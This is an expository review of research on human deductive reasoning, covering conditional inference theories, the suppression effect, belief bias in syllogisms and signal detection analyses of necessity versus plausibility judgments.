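This explains AC and DA more directly than mental logic does, because people make these errors whenever they overlook the case in which Anna is at the cinema with her phone off. It also fits Braithwaite and Rafferty's observation that, on tests of conditional reasoning, people who do well on the valid forms often do no better on the invalid ones, and sometimes do worse. Someone who considers only two cases gets both valid forms right and both invalid ones wrong, and so would look like a good logician on a test of valid arguments alone.

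The need to consider several cases also makes other kinds of argument hard. Johnson-Laird's *Logical Thinking* includes a problem that asks whether Arthur is related to Charles, given that Arthur is not related to Bill and Bill is not related to Charles. Most of the university students saw that the premises leave the question open, but one or two concluded that Arthur and Charles were unrelated, presumably because they imagined three unrelated people and stopped there. Johnson-Laird attributes such mistakes to the limits of working memory, because people differ in ability mainly on problems that need more than one mental model.

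The strongest evidence for models over rules comes from errors that people find compelling. Johnson-Laird gives the example of a menu that allows a diner the bread, or else the soup or else the salad. If the diner takes the bread, are the soup and the salad both still allowed? Nearly everyone answers no. But if "or else" means that one part is true and the other false, then taking the bread makes "the soup or else the salad" false, and it is false if the diner has both. According to the model theory, people represent what is true in each possibility and neglect what is false, so they picture the bread alone, the soup alone and the salad alone. Valid rules alone could not produce this error. The example depends on a strict reading of "or else", though. A diner may reasonably take the menu to offer one of three dishes, and on that reading "no" is correct.

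O'Brien, Braine and Yang, however, found in two experiments that people avoided errors that the model theory predicts and routinely drew valid conclusions that should be too hard if people had to keep track of every model. Rules better explain long, easy chains of inference, such as the letter problem that led students from P to "not S", while models explain why people overlook cases.

### Probability: how likely is q, given p?

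Both of these accounts treat an inference as something that either follows or does not. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue instead that people mostly judge how likely the conclusion is. On their account, and on a related one by Jonathan Evans and David Over, "if p then q" means that q is highly probable given p. Evans and Over call their account suppositional because people suppose p and ask how strongly they would then believe q. In Braine and O'Brien's theory people also suppose p, but the result is a proof rather than a degree of belief.

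Suppose someone has observed Anna on 100 afternoons, with these (invented) results:

| | Phone off | Phone on |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 45 | 5 |
| Not at work | 15 | 35 |

For MP, the probability that her phone is off when she is at work is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. For MT, the probability that she is not at work when her phone is on is 35 out of 40, or 88 per cent. The probability is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent, for AC, and 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent, for DA. People accept the four forms in this order, and the calculation needs neither a proof nor a search for cases.

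The gap between MP and MT grows if Anna is usually at work. Suppose she works on 80 of the 100 afternoons, and her phone is off on 72 of those and on 10 of the other 20. MP is still 90 per cent (72 of 80). Her phone is on for 18 afternoons, and she is away from work on only 10 of those, so MT falls to 56 per cent. On this account, people accept MT less because finding her phone on may be better evidence that today is an exception than that she is away.

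The account gives a single explanation for why people accept valid arguments less than fully and invalid ones more than they should. But if the conditional has no exceptions, the account puts both MP and MT at 100 per cent, so it can explain the gap between them only if people keep some doubt about a premise that the experimenter has told them to assume. Liu and Chou suggest that some people do, because they cannot fully set aside what they know about the world. With letters or invented categories, though, participants have no experience from which to estimate probabilities, so the theorist has to suppose that they assume some.

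O'Brien objects that an estimate of how likely q is, given p, leaves out what "if" and "or" contribute. In Liu and Chou's account, people first judge the conclusion from the second premise and their own knowledge, and only then take account of the conditional. That procedure needs a main premise, a second premise and a proposed conclusion. The five letter premises were not arranged this way and came with no proposed conclusion, yet students drew the same inferences in the same order. Braithwaite and Rafferty raise another difficulty, from mathematics, doubting that anyone can sensibly say how probable it is that the sum of two unspecified numbers is even.

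### When knowledge blocks a valid inference

*Development and necessary norms of reasoning* stresses that the subject of an argument greatly affects how people reason, since even educated adults answer differently when formally identical arguments are about different things. Much of this variation depends on two kinds of counterexample to a conditional such as "if it rains (p), the lawn gets wet (q)". An alternative is another way for q to come about, as when a sprinkler wets the lawn although it isn't raining. A disabling condition, or disabler, prevents q although p is true, as when a tarpaulin keeps the lawn dry in the rain.

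In 1991, Denise Cummins and colleagues showed that when people reason about everyday causes and effects, they accept AC and DA less if they can think of many alternative causes. They accept MP and MT less if they can think of many disablers, conditions that would prevent the effect, even though both forms are valid. Later researchers repeated these findings. Given that water freezes at 0°C and that this water is at 0°C, most people will conclude that it will freeze. They are less willing to conclude that a dropped cup will break, since a metal cup falling a short way may survive.

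Byrne showed in 1989 that one extra sentence can have the same effect. When given the premises "if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "she has an essay to write", 96 per cent of people concluded that the student would study late. Among other participants, who also read "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent did. Psychologists call this the suppression effect. When the extra sentence instead gave another reason for studying, such as having textbooks to read, people still accepted MP but mostly stopped accepting AC and DA.

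Byrne argued that the result counts against mental rules. Psychologists had taken the easy suppression of AC and DA by an alternative as a sign that people have no rules for those forms. By the same reasoning, the suppression of MP would show that people have no rule for it either. Defenders of mental logic answer that the sentence about the library changes what people believe, not how they infer. It reminds them that the library might be closed, so they stop believing that an essay is enough to keep her there, and they cannot use a rule to draw a conclusion from a premise they no longer accept. O'Brien likewise holds that mental logic does not explain on its own how content affects people's acceptance of premises, and treats that effect as a useful supplement to the theory.

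People often reason by giving up premises. In an example from *Deductive reasoning*, someone believes that if anyone pulled the trigger, the pistol fired, and that someone did pull it, but then learns that the pistol did not fire. At least one of the two beliefs must be false, but logic doesn't determine which. People tend to look for an explanation, such as that somebody had emptied the pistol, and so give up the conditional. In logic, by contrast, adding a premise never makes a valid conclusion invalid. Someone who withdraws the conclusion about the library is therefore reasoning well if asked what to believe, but making a mistake if asked what follows from the premises as stated.

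Johnson-Laird gives an example in which knowledge seems to override logical form. The premises are that if a certain woman played an instrument, it was not the flute, and that she played the flute. By modus tollens, she played no instrument, but people are reluctant to accept this conclusion because they know that a flute is an instrument. Johnson-Laird argues that people use this knowledge while building their mental models, so they never represent someone playing a flute but no instrument. The example is weaker evidence against rules than it seems, because the premises cannot both be true if a flute is an instrument, and people who reject the conclusion may be rejecting the premises.

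The probabilistic account explains all these results easily, because a disabler lowers the probability of q given p, but it does not explain how people come to think of the disabler. Henry Markovits proposes that people retrieve counterexamples from long-term memory while they reason, and that each one lets them build a model of the case it belongs to. In 1999, he and Geneviève Janveau-Brennan found that children who were better at coming up with examples for some conditionals also reasoned differently about conditionals on other subjects. He inferred that reasoning depends on skill at searching memory as well as on knowledge of the particular subject.

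### Knowing the right examples

Braithwaite and Rafferty tested whether specific knowledge also matters, using algebra because people vary widely in how much of it they know. Their conditionals, such as "if m and n are both even, then m+n is even", had no exceptions and so no disablers. They did have alternatives. For example, 3 and 5 are not both even, but their sum is even.

In the first of four studies, 84 students in Florida reasoned about conditionals involving ordinary algebra, everyday events, invented kinds of number and an invented fruit. The researchers told them not to use what they knew about mathematics. Students who knew more algebra still reasoned better about the algebra conditionals, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on the other three sets.

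In the second study, 99 students thought aloud. They mentioned examples on about 22 per cent of the algebra problems, ranging from 9 per cent for MP to 35 per cent for DA. Examples did not always help. One student, told that m+n was even, tried 3+2 and 6+3, which did not fit the premise because their sums are odd, and concluded that both numbers had to be even.

The third study asked 87 people to produce an example of each case. People who could do this reasoned better, even after the researchers controlled for general algebra knowledge and everyday reasoning. In 62 per cent of the errors in producing examples, people answered "none" when an example existed, and in the other 38 per cent they gave an example that did not fit the case. People must therefore work out which case an example belongs to as well as retrieve it from memory. The best predictor of a person's answer to an argument was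 whether that person could find examples for the two cases that fit its second premise. General skill with examples was a weaker predictor, which makes it harder to explain the result by intelligence alone.

The last study tested cause and effect. Before reasoning about half of the conditionals, 103 students sorted ready-made examples into the four possible cases and corrected their mistakes. The table shows how often they then answered correctly. For AC and DA, the correct answer was "neither of the above".

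| | Without sorting examples | After sorting examples |
|---|---|---|
| MP | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| MT | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| AC | 42.5% | 53.6% |
| DA | 49.3% | 65.0% |

Sorting examples did not improve MP, which the students already drew almost perfectly. It helped with the invalid forms, as expected if people accept AC and DA because no counterexample occurs to them. It also improved MT, and it could not have done so by removing doubts about the conditionals, because they have no exceptions. According to the model theory, the examples made it easier to think of the case MT requires, in which neither part of the conditional is true. A rule theorist could answer that the sorting task used the same phrases as the conditionals and so helped students understand them. Braithwaite and Rafferty accept that this may account for some of the improvement, since better knowledge of examples explained only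 part of it.

A probabilistic theorist might treat such examples as a small mental sample from which people estimate how likely a conclusion is. Braithwaite and Rafferty see a difficulty with this, because mathematicians deliberately look for improbable cases when they want to refute a conjecture, and one such case is enough to show an argument is invalid. They are less sure that ordinary students search this way.

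People may also differ in how they reason. Markovits and colleagues distinguish those who look for counterexamples from those who estimate how likely the conclusion is. The strategy someone uses on an abstract test predicts performance on a range of other reasoning tasks, even after controlling for general mental ability. Averages such as those in the table combine the two groups, so a theory may describe one group accurately and still fit the average poorly.

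## When belief and logic disagree, which do people follow?

Knowledge of a subject can help people reason by supplying a counterexample, but it can also make a conclusion look true before they have considered the premises. The best-known measurement of this effect, called belief bias, is in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). The study used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion relating three categories.

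Psychologists had studied belief bias since the 1920s, but many of the older experiments were flawed. Some used badly worded problems, and others asked people to rate the truth and the validity of the same arguments in one session. In 1978 Revlin and Leirer argued that the bias was weak once one allowed for people misreading the premises, for example by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A. One of their problems asked what follows if no US governors belong to the Harem Club and some Arabian sheiks do. They counted "no Arabian sheiks are US governors" as the believable answer and "some Arabian sheiks are not US governors" as the logical one. But the logical answer is also true, so people could choose it without contradicting their beliefs.

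### The Plymouth experiments

In their first experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard, of Plymouth Polytechnic in England, had 24 undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words. The passages were written like news articles, with the two premises placed among other sentences. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true, and answer "yes" if the conclusion "necessarily follows from the statements in the passage" and "no" otherwise.

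All the premises began with "no" or "some", because such sentences keep their meaning when people reverse them. If no cigarettes are inexpensive, then nothing inexpensive is a cigarette. Every conclusion had the form "some … are not …", so its wording could not make one kind of argument more attractive than another. These are the four arguments about cigarettes, without the surrounding passage, and the share of students who accepted each type:

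| | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
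| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The two middle rows have the same premises. If some cigarettes are inexpensive and nothing addictive is, then those cigarettes cannot be addictive, so the unbelievable conclusion follows. The believable one doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Twice as many students accepted the believable conclusion as the unbelievable one.

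The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the procedure had caused the bias. One group received the two premises without a passage, another thought aloud while working, and a third did not have to explain anything. All the groups answered similarly. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues rearranged the terms in some of the premises and told 32 students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically.

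| | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| All three, weighted by number of students | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

Later papers quote different figures from this work. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that people accepted 90 per cent of invalid but believable arguments, which fits the first experiment but not the other two.

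The students responded to both logic and belief. In the combined figures, they accepted about 72 per cent of the valid arguments and 41 per cent of the invalid ones, and 80 per cent of the believable conclusions and 33 per cent of the unbelievable ones. Belief mattered more when the argument was invalid, changing acceptance by 61 percentage points, compared with 33 points for valid arguments. Psychologists call this pattern, in which the effect of belief depends on validity, an interaction. For nearly three decades, most theories of belief bias tried to explain it.

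### Why would belief matter more for invalid arguments?

According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept believable conclusions without checking them, and examine the logic only when a conclusion looks false. This is one of the two main explanations that Newstead, Pollard and colleagues consider in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It can explain the 92 per cent in the first experiment. It also predicts that the Plymouth students who thought aloud would mention the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. But they talked about the conclusion alone on 43 per cent of the believable problems and 38 per cent of the unbelievable ones, which is too small a difference to explain the interaction.

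The students who thought aloud reasoned from the premises to the conclusion about a quarter of the time. Even then they accepted 54 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They did better on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, accepting 70 per cent. Students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion in one arrangement of the premises were hardly more likely than the others to accept one in the other arrangement, so the students did not divide into those who followed logic and those who followed belief.

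Another account, misinterpreted necessity, holds that people do check the premises but don't fully understand what "necessarily" requires. The premises of these invalid arguments neither establish the conclusion nor rule it out, so people who see that the conclusion is possible may let belief decide. In valid arguments the premises do establish the conclusion, so belief should matter less. This account fits the interaction well but doesn't explain why nearly half of the students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

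Johnson-Laird and Jane Oakhill developed a third account from his theory of mental models. If a conclusion holds in the first model people build and they believe it, they accept it without searching further. If they don't believe it, they search for a counterexample and reject the conclusion if they find one. A valid argument has no counterexample, so they should accept its conclusion however odd it looks. Many students rejected such conclusions, so belief must also have some effect apart from prompting the search.

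All three accounts imply that belief changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A fourth account implies that belief changes only how willing people are to call an argument valid.

### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate people's willingness to call arguments valid from their skill at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In reasoning experiments, a hit is accepting a valid argument and a false alarm is accepting an invalid one. Psychologists using the theory assume that each argument gives a person an impression of strength, which varies but is stronger on average for valid arguments. They also assume that the person says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds some cutoff.

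Suppose that the impressions made by invalid arguments follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those made by valid arguments follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). If the cutoff is *c*, then

hit rate = Φ(*d′* − *c*) and false alarm rate = Φ(−*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Skill at telling valid from invalid is *d′*, and willingness to say "valid" depends on *c*. The table shows what happens when a person's skill stays at *d′* = 1 and only the cutoff moves. The last two rows come from Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*.

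| Cutoff | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (very willing to say "valid") | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| 1.5 (reluctant) | 31% | 7% | 24 points |

If logical skill is scored by subtracting false alarms from hits, this person scores more than twice as high with a cutoff of 0 as with a cutoff of −1, though the skill is the same. When someone already accepts almost every valid argument, lowering the cutoff can add few hits but still adds many false alarms. The subtraction is fair only if a change in willingness to accept arguments changes both rates by the same number of points.

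A belief effect could therefore create an interaction on its own. If people use a lower cutoff for believable conclusions, the gap between hits and false alarms can shrink, making it look as though they reason less well about things they believe. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit made this argument in 2010. In one of their experiments, people judged abstract arguments, half of them valid. The researchers told one group that 85 per cent were valid and another that 15 per cent were. The first group had 79 per cent hits and 67 per cent false alarms, a gap of 12 points (results reprinted in Rotello and Heit, *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, 2014). The second had 55 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms, a gap of 24 points, so expecting fewer valid arguments had doubled the apparent effect of logic.

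Dube, Rotello and Heit then varied believability:

| | Hits | False alarms | Difference | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 |

Measured by subtraction, the gap is 44 per cent larger for unbelievable conclusions, while *d′* is only 17 per cent larger. Participants had also rated their confidence. Each confidence level can serve as a separate cutoff, so the researchers could plot how hits rise with false alarms. The plots were curved, as signal detection theory predicts, rather than straight, as the subtraction assumes. When the researchers also allowed the two bell curves to have different widths, belief made no difference to skill.

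The same problem affects comparisons between arguments on which belief and logic agree and arguments on which they conflict. Using *H* for hits, *F* for false alarms, and *B* and *U* for believable and unbelievable conclusions, the accuracy on each kind is:

- agreement: ½(*H*<sub>B</sub> + 1 − *F*<sub>U</sub>)
- conflict: ½(*H*<sub>U</sub> + 1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>)

Subtracting accuracy on conflict problems from accuracy on agreement problems leaves ½(*H*<sub>B</sub> + *F*<sub>B</sub>) − ½(*H*<sub>U</sub> + *F*<sub>U</sub>), which is the difference in how often people say "valid" to believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the table above, accuracy is 77 per cent for agreement and about 54 per cent for conflict. Rotello and Heit point out that brain-imaging researchers had treated such a difference as a sign of the effort of resolving a conflict. Those researchers had found that part of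 the right prefrontal cortex was more active on conflict problems, and had inferred that it suppressed belief. Rotello and Heit argue that the activity may instead reflect people's willingness to say "valid".

Researchers disagree about signal detection theory. In 2000 Klauer and colleagues proposed that a person either detects whether an argument is valid or, failing that, guesses. On this model, hits and false alarms rise along a straight line as people become more willing to guess "valid", and Klauer's results still suggested that belief affects skill. So the conclusion that belief changes only the cutoff depends partly on how one thinks people judge validity.

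### The meta-analysis of 22 studies

Trippas and colleagues tested the 2010 conclusion on a much larger body of data. They gathered individual answers from 22 studies, in which 993 participants had judged syllogisms on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Their statistical model allowed for differences between people, studies and forms of argument, which earlier analyses had usually ignored. Averaging over people can give a misleading *d′*. For example, if two people both have a *d′* of 1 but their cutoffs are 0 and 1.5, their average hit and false alarm rates give a *d′* of only 0.76.

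On the index of skill that Trippas and colleagues used, the average was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and their plausible ranges overlapped almost completely. The data raised the odds that the difference was practically zero about sevenfold. The two bell curves also had about equal widths. When the researchers deliberately pooled everyone's answers, the widths seemed to differ for unbelievable conclusions, so earlier signs of unequal widths may have come from pooling.

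This evidence is narrow. All but one of the 22 data sets came from Trippas and co-workers or from Dube, Heit and Rotello, and 21 of the 22 drew on only 16 forms of syllogism.

People may accept believable conclusions more often because they set a lower cutoff for them, or because believable arguments, valid and invalid alike, seem stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, compared these explanations by giving some participants a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions and others only one kind. If believable arguments only seemed stronger, people who saw one kind should have adjusted their cutoff to match, and the bias should have disappeared. It was about as large as with mixed conclusions, which supports the view that people require less evidence before accepting what they already believe.

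### Differences between people

The Plymouth figures fit this picture less easily than the later data. If the two bell curves have equal widths, the combined results for the 120 students give a *d′* of about 0.6 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. These are averages over a fairly small group, but the difference is large enough to suggest that belief affected how well some of the students reasoned.

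Trippas and colleagues found such a difference when they looked more closely at one of their studies. 182 of its participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The tempting answer is 5 days, but each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, so the correct answer is 100 days. The researchers called the 111 people who solved at least one problem analytic and the 71 who solved none intuitive.

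| *d′* | Believable conclusions | Unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Intuitive | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The analytic group told valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions were unbelievable, as Johnson-Laird's theory predicts if people search for counterexamples to conclusions they doubt. The intuitive group, if anything, did slightly worse with unbelievable conclusions. Guyote and Sternberg's transitive-chain theory (1981) predicts such a disadvantage because unbelievable material is harder to hold and combine in the mind.

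Mixing the two groups could hide the effect of belief on skill, but the intuitive group's difference is too small to cancel the analytic group's. Other conditions probably matter. According to Rotello and Heit, an earlier study by Trippas found that belief affected accuracy only among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and unlimited time. The categories are also rough, since people needed only one correct answer out of three to count as analytic.

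### Replications and the size of the effect

Psychologists have replicated the basic bias many times. In the first experiment in Robison and Unsworth (2016), *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, 157 people answered more slowly and less accurately when validity and believability conflicted. The lower accuracy is the belief effect in another form, by Rotello and Heit's algebra, but the slower answers are separate evidence that the conflict made the task harder.

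Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 625 English-speaking participants in the United Kingdom, mainly to compare people with language models, which showed a similar bias. They wrote new arguments in sets of four that shared the same three terms. One valid, believable argument was "all reptiles are animals; no flowers are animals; so no flowers are reptiles". Each person judged only one syllogism, so neither practice nor comparison with other conclusions could have influenced the answers.

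People tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, and were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. This repeats the 1983 pattern with different arguments and a broader group of participants. Much of this pattern could arise if people set a lower cutoff for accepting believable conclusions, without any change in how well they reason.

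Belief's effect on which arguments people accept now seems smaller than it did in 1983. The meta-analysis estimates that, on average, believable arguments are 0.28 higher than unbelievable ones on the scale of argument strength, and valid arguments are 0.45 higher than invalid ones, so belief had about three fifths as much influence as logic. If the cutoff for accepting an argument lies midway along the scale, people would accept believable arguments about 20 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones. The difference was nearly 24 points in the 2010 experiment and 47 in the combined Plymouth figures.

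The news-like passages don't explain the larger effect in Plymouth, because the students who read only the premises showed it too. Practice may partly explain the difference. The Plymouth students judged four or eight arguments each, while people in most of the later studies judged between 32 and 64 and may have learned to pay more attention to form. On arguments where belief and logic conflicted, the Plymouth students gave the logical answer 27, 48 and 43 per cent of the time in the three experiments. In the 2010 experiment, people did so about 54 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than by guessing.

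## Do people answer differently when asked what must be true and what is likely?

Participants in the belief-bias experiments had to say whether a conclusion must be true, but some may have judged whether it was likely instead. Researchers can test this by asking both questions about the same arguments. People who distinguish necessity from plausibility should call many conclusions likely but not necessary, and should accept valid arguments under either question.

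### Jill in the mud

Lance Rips made this comparison in *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001). Some participants judged whether arguments were deductively correct, and others judged whether the same arguments were inductively strong, meaning that the premises made the conclusion plausible. Rips was testing the theory that people place every argument on a single scale of strength, and call it strong if it passes one cutoff and valid if it passes a higher one. If the theory were right, changing the question would move the cutoff but could not change which of two arguments was stronger.

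Rips therefore needed arguments that might change places. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, describe two of them:

- Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean; so she rolls in the mud (valid, but with an odd premise).
- Jill rolls in the mud; so she rolls in it and gets dirty (invalid, but plausible).

People judging correctness more often accepted arguments like the one about getting clean, while people judging strength more often accepted those like the one about getting dirty. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

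The people judging strength cannot have been working out how likely the conclusion is if the premises are true. If Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, she certainly rolls in the mud, so the valid argument should get the highest possible score. The invalid argument can at best equal it, because Jill might wear overalls and stay clean. These people probably rated the valid argument lower because its premise was strange, or the invalid one higher because its events go together.

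Heit and Rotello suggested that people might still use a single scale for both judgments but apply it to different information. People judging plausibility may add a premise of their own, such as that rolling in the mud tends to make people dirty, while people judging validity may not.

### Arguments without content

To remove this possibility, Heit and Rotello replaced the events with letters. For example, "Jill does D and Jill does R; therefore Jill does D" is valid, and "Robert does not do V; therefore Robert does S" is not. Forty students at the University of Warwick judged whether the premises "necessarily" made the conclusion true, and another 40 judged whether they made it "plausible". A second experiment, with 48 students in each group, used arguments about categories. "All birds have property C; therefore all robins have property C" is valid for anyone who knows that robins are birds,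 and the reverse argument is invalid.

| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Average *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, "necessarily" | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| Letters, "plausible" | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Categories, "necessarily" | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Categories, "plausible" | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |

The word "necessarily" more than halved acceptance of invalid arguments and hardly changed acceptance of valid ones. It also roughly doubled *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish the two. A stricter cutoff alone would have left *d′* unchanged, so Heit and Rotello concluded that people asked about necessity were both stricter and better at telling valid from invalid arguments.

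This conclusion depends on a small number of answers. If the "plausible" group had the same skill as the "necessarily" group and only a lower cutoff, then by the signal detection formula with equal curves it would have accepted about 98 per cent of the valid letter arguments and 99 per cent of the valid category arguments. It accepted 93 and 88 per cent. The difference in skill therefore comes from the few valid arguments that people did not find even plausible, and rejecting a valid argument is a mistake under either question. Some of these mistakes were related to how typical an animal or fruit was of its category. The "plausible" group accepted 90 per cent of the valid arguments about typical members such as robins, but 85 per cent of those about unusual members such as penguins. The "necessarily" group showed the same gap, at 94 and 89 per cent.

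Heit and Rotello thought it was too early to rule out a single process. As an alternative, they suggested that people use both quick associations and slower deliberation, and rely more on deliberation when asked about validity.

### Campfires

In 2011, Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer returned to meaningful content in two experiments, which Todorovikj and Ragni (2021) describe in *Deductive vs. Inductive Instructions*. One conditional in the experiments was "if a campfire goes out, then water has been poured on it". Given that a campfire goes out, it follows by modus ponens (MP) that water has been poured on it, though most campfires just burn out. Given that water has been poured on it, affirming the consequent (AC) concludes that it goes out, which does not follow but is nearly always true. Reversing the conditional makes MP plausible and AC implausible, so the materials separate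 validity from plausibility in the same way as the four-cell design.

Two groups rated conclusions from 0 to 100. One rated how valid each conclusion was, assuming the premises and ignoring what they knew, and the other rated how likely it was, using what they knew. There were 40 people in the first experiment and 55 in the second. A conclusion's logical validity affected the validity ratings more than the likelihood ratings, while its plausibility affected the likelihood ratings more. Singmann and Klauer inferred from this pattern, called a double dissociation, that at least two processes contribute to reasoning with conditionals. But when they re-analysed four earlier experiments, they found that a single process could explain the results.

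### What could be true and what must be true

Logic determines whether an invalid conclusion is possible, but not whether it is likely. A conclusion is possible if it is true in at least one case that the premises allow, and necessary if it is true in all of them. In *Reasoning about necessity and possibility*, Evans, Handley and colleagues (1999) used syllogisms to test Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. In the second of their three experiments, 120 people judged conclusions from all 64 combinations of premises that a syllogism can have. Half judged whether the conclusions were necessary, and half whether they were possible.

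People accepted more conclusions as possible than as necessary, but not by much. *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024) reports that, for half of the premise pairs, people accepted an average of about 3.1 of the eight conclusions per pair as necessary and 4.6 as possible.

Evans and his co-workers also found that people often accepted some invalid conclusions as necessary but seldom accepted others, though all were possible. Suppose that all the surgeons are cyclists and some of the cyclists are vegetarians. Some of the surgeons could be vegetarians, or none of them could be, so neither conclusion is necessary. According to the model theory, people first picture a few surgeons who cycle, then imagine some of these cyclists as vegetarians, so it seems to follow that some surgeons are vegetarians. To see that perhaps none are, people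 have to think of cyclists who are not surgeons. They should therefore accept "some" as necessary more often than "none". A computer version of the theory accounted for the errors that Evans and his co-workers found.

People accept some merely possible conclusions as necessary, but not others. If they simply confused "must be true" with "could be true", they would accept them all. The uneven pattern also counts against the misinterpreted necessity account of belief bias, which treats all merely possible conclusions alike. People tend to accept a conclusion when it is true in the first case they think of and they don't look for another case.

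Brand and colleagues repeated the comparison and added the question of what is likely. They gave people all 64 premise pairs, each with a list of eight conclusions and the option "none". They asked 100 people to choose every conclusion that was necessary, another 50 to choose those that were possible, and another 49 to use their intuition to choose those that were likely.

| Question | Options chosen, on average | Options that were correct, on average | "None" chosen |
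|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 2.2 | 1.3 | 23% |
| Likely | 2.3 | – | 12% |
| Possible | 3.1 | 7.3 | 13% |

People should have chosen more than five times as many conclusions when asked what was possible as when asked what was necessary, but they chose only about 40 per cent more. They marked too many conclusions as necessary and far too few as possible. Fewer than three in ten of the conclusions they marked as necessary were correct. Of those they marked as possible, 98 per cent were correct, but they found little more than a third of all the possible conclusions. They missed so many partly because most of them took "some" to exclude "all". Choosing from a list may also have encouraged them to stop after a few conclusions, which people cannot do when they have to judge each one separately.

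Answers about what was likely generally fell between answers about what was necessary and answers about what was possible. The most common combination of choices under "likely" matched the most common one under "necessary" for 78 per cent of the premise pairs, and the most common one under "possible" for 94 per cent. When asked what was likely, people who did well on a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test gave answers closer to those for "necessary" (83 per cent matched) than people who did badly (74 per cent). The more reflective people apparently followed logic to some extent even when the question did not require it.

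### One scale with two cutoffs

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, defend the single scale. They built one-process and two-process mathematical models from signal detection theory and compared them with Singmann and Klauer's data, a database of earlier studies and a new experiment. They rejected almost all the models they were able to test, including every model with two dimensions. The only one that fitted all three data sets had a single scale of argument strength, with separate cutoffs for the two questions. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, found that a single process could also explain the results of three further experiments.

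Their method uses only the direction in which acceptance changes between conditions, not the size of the change. Its simplest form is state-trace analysis. As an invented example, suppose that four arguments have the strengths shown in the table, and that people accept an argument as "must be true" above a cutoff of 2.0 and as "likely" above a cutoff of 0.6. The acceptance percentages come from the formula used for hits and false alarms, Φ(strength − cutoff).

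| Argument | Strength | Accepted as "must be true" | Accepted as "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 3.1 | 86% | 99% |
| Valid, implausible | 2.6 | 73% | 98% |
| Invalid, plausible | 1.2 | 21% | 73% |
| Invalid, implausible | 0 | 2% | 27% |

On average, validity raises acceptance by 68 percentage points under "must be true" and by 48.5 under "likely". Plausibility raises it by 16 points under "must be true" and by 23.5 under "likely". This looks like a double dissociation, but every number came from a single scale. The pattern arises because percentages cannot go above 100 or below 0, as does the misleading interaction in the belief-bias experiments.

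A state-trace analysis plots each argument as a point, with its "must be true" percentage on the horizontal axis and its "likely" percentage on the vertical axis. The four points here are (2, 27), (21, 73), (73, 98) and (86, 99), so each point to the right is also higher. This always happens if both answers depend on a single scale of argument strength and people never accept a stronger argument less often than a weaker one. If people had called the valid, implausible argument likely only 60 per cent of the time, its point would be (73, 60), to the right of the invalid, plausible argument but below it. The two arguments would then rank in opposite orders on the two questions, as Rips's did, and a single scale could not explain it.

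A small reversal in the percentages could be due to chance. The statistical test therefore finds the percentages closest to the data that keep the arguments in one order. In this example, it moves the 73 and the 60 to a shared value of 66.5. It then simulates many experiments in which those percentages are true and checks how often chance produces a mismatch at least as large as the one in the data.

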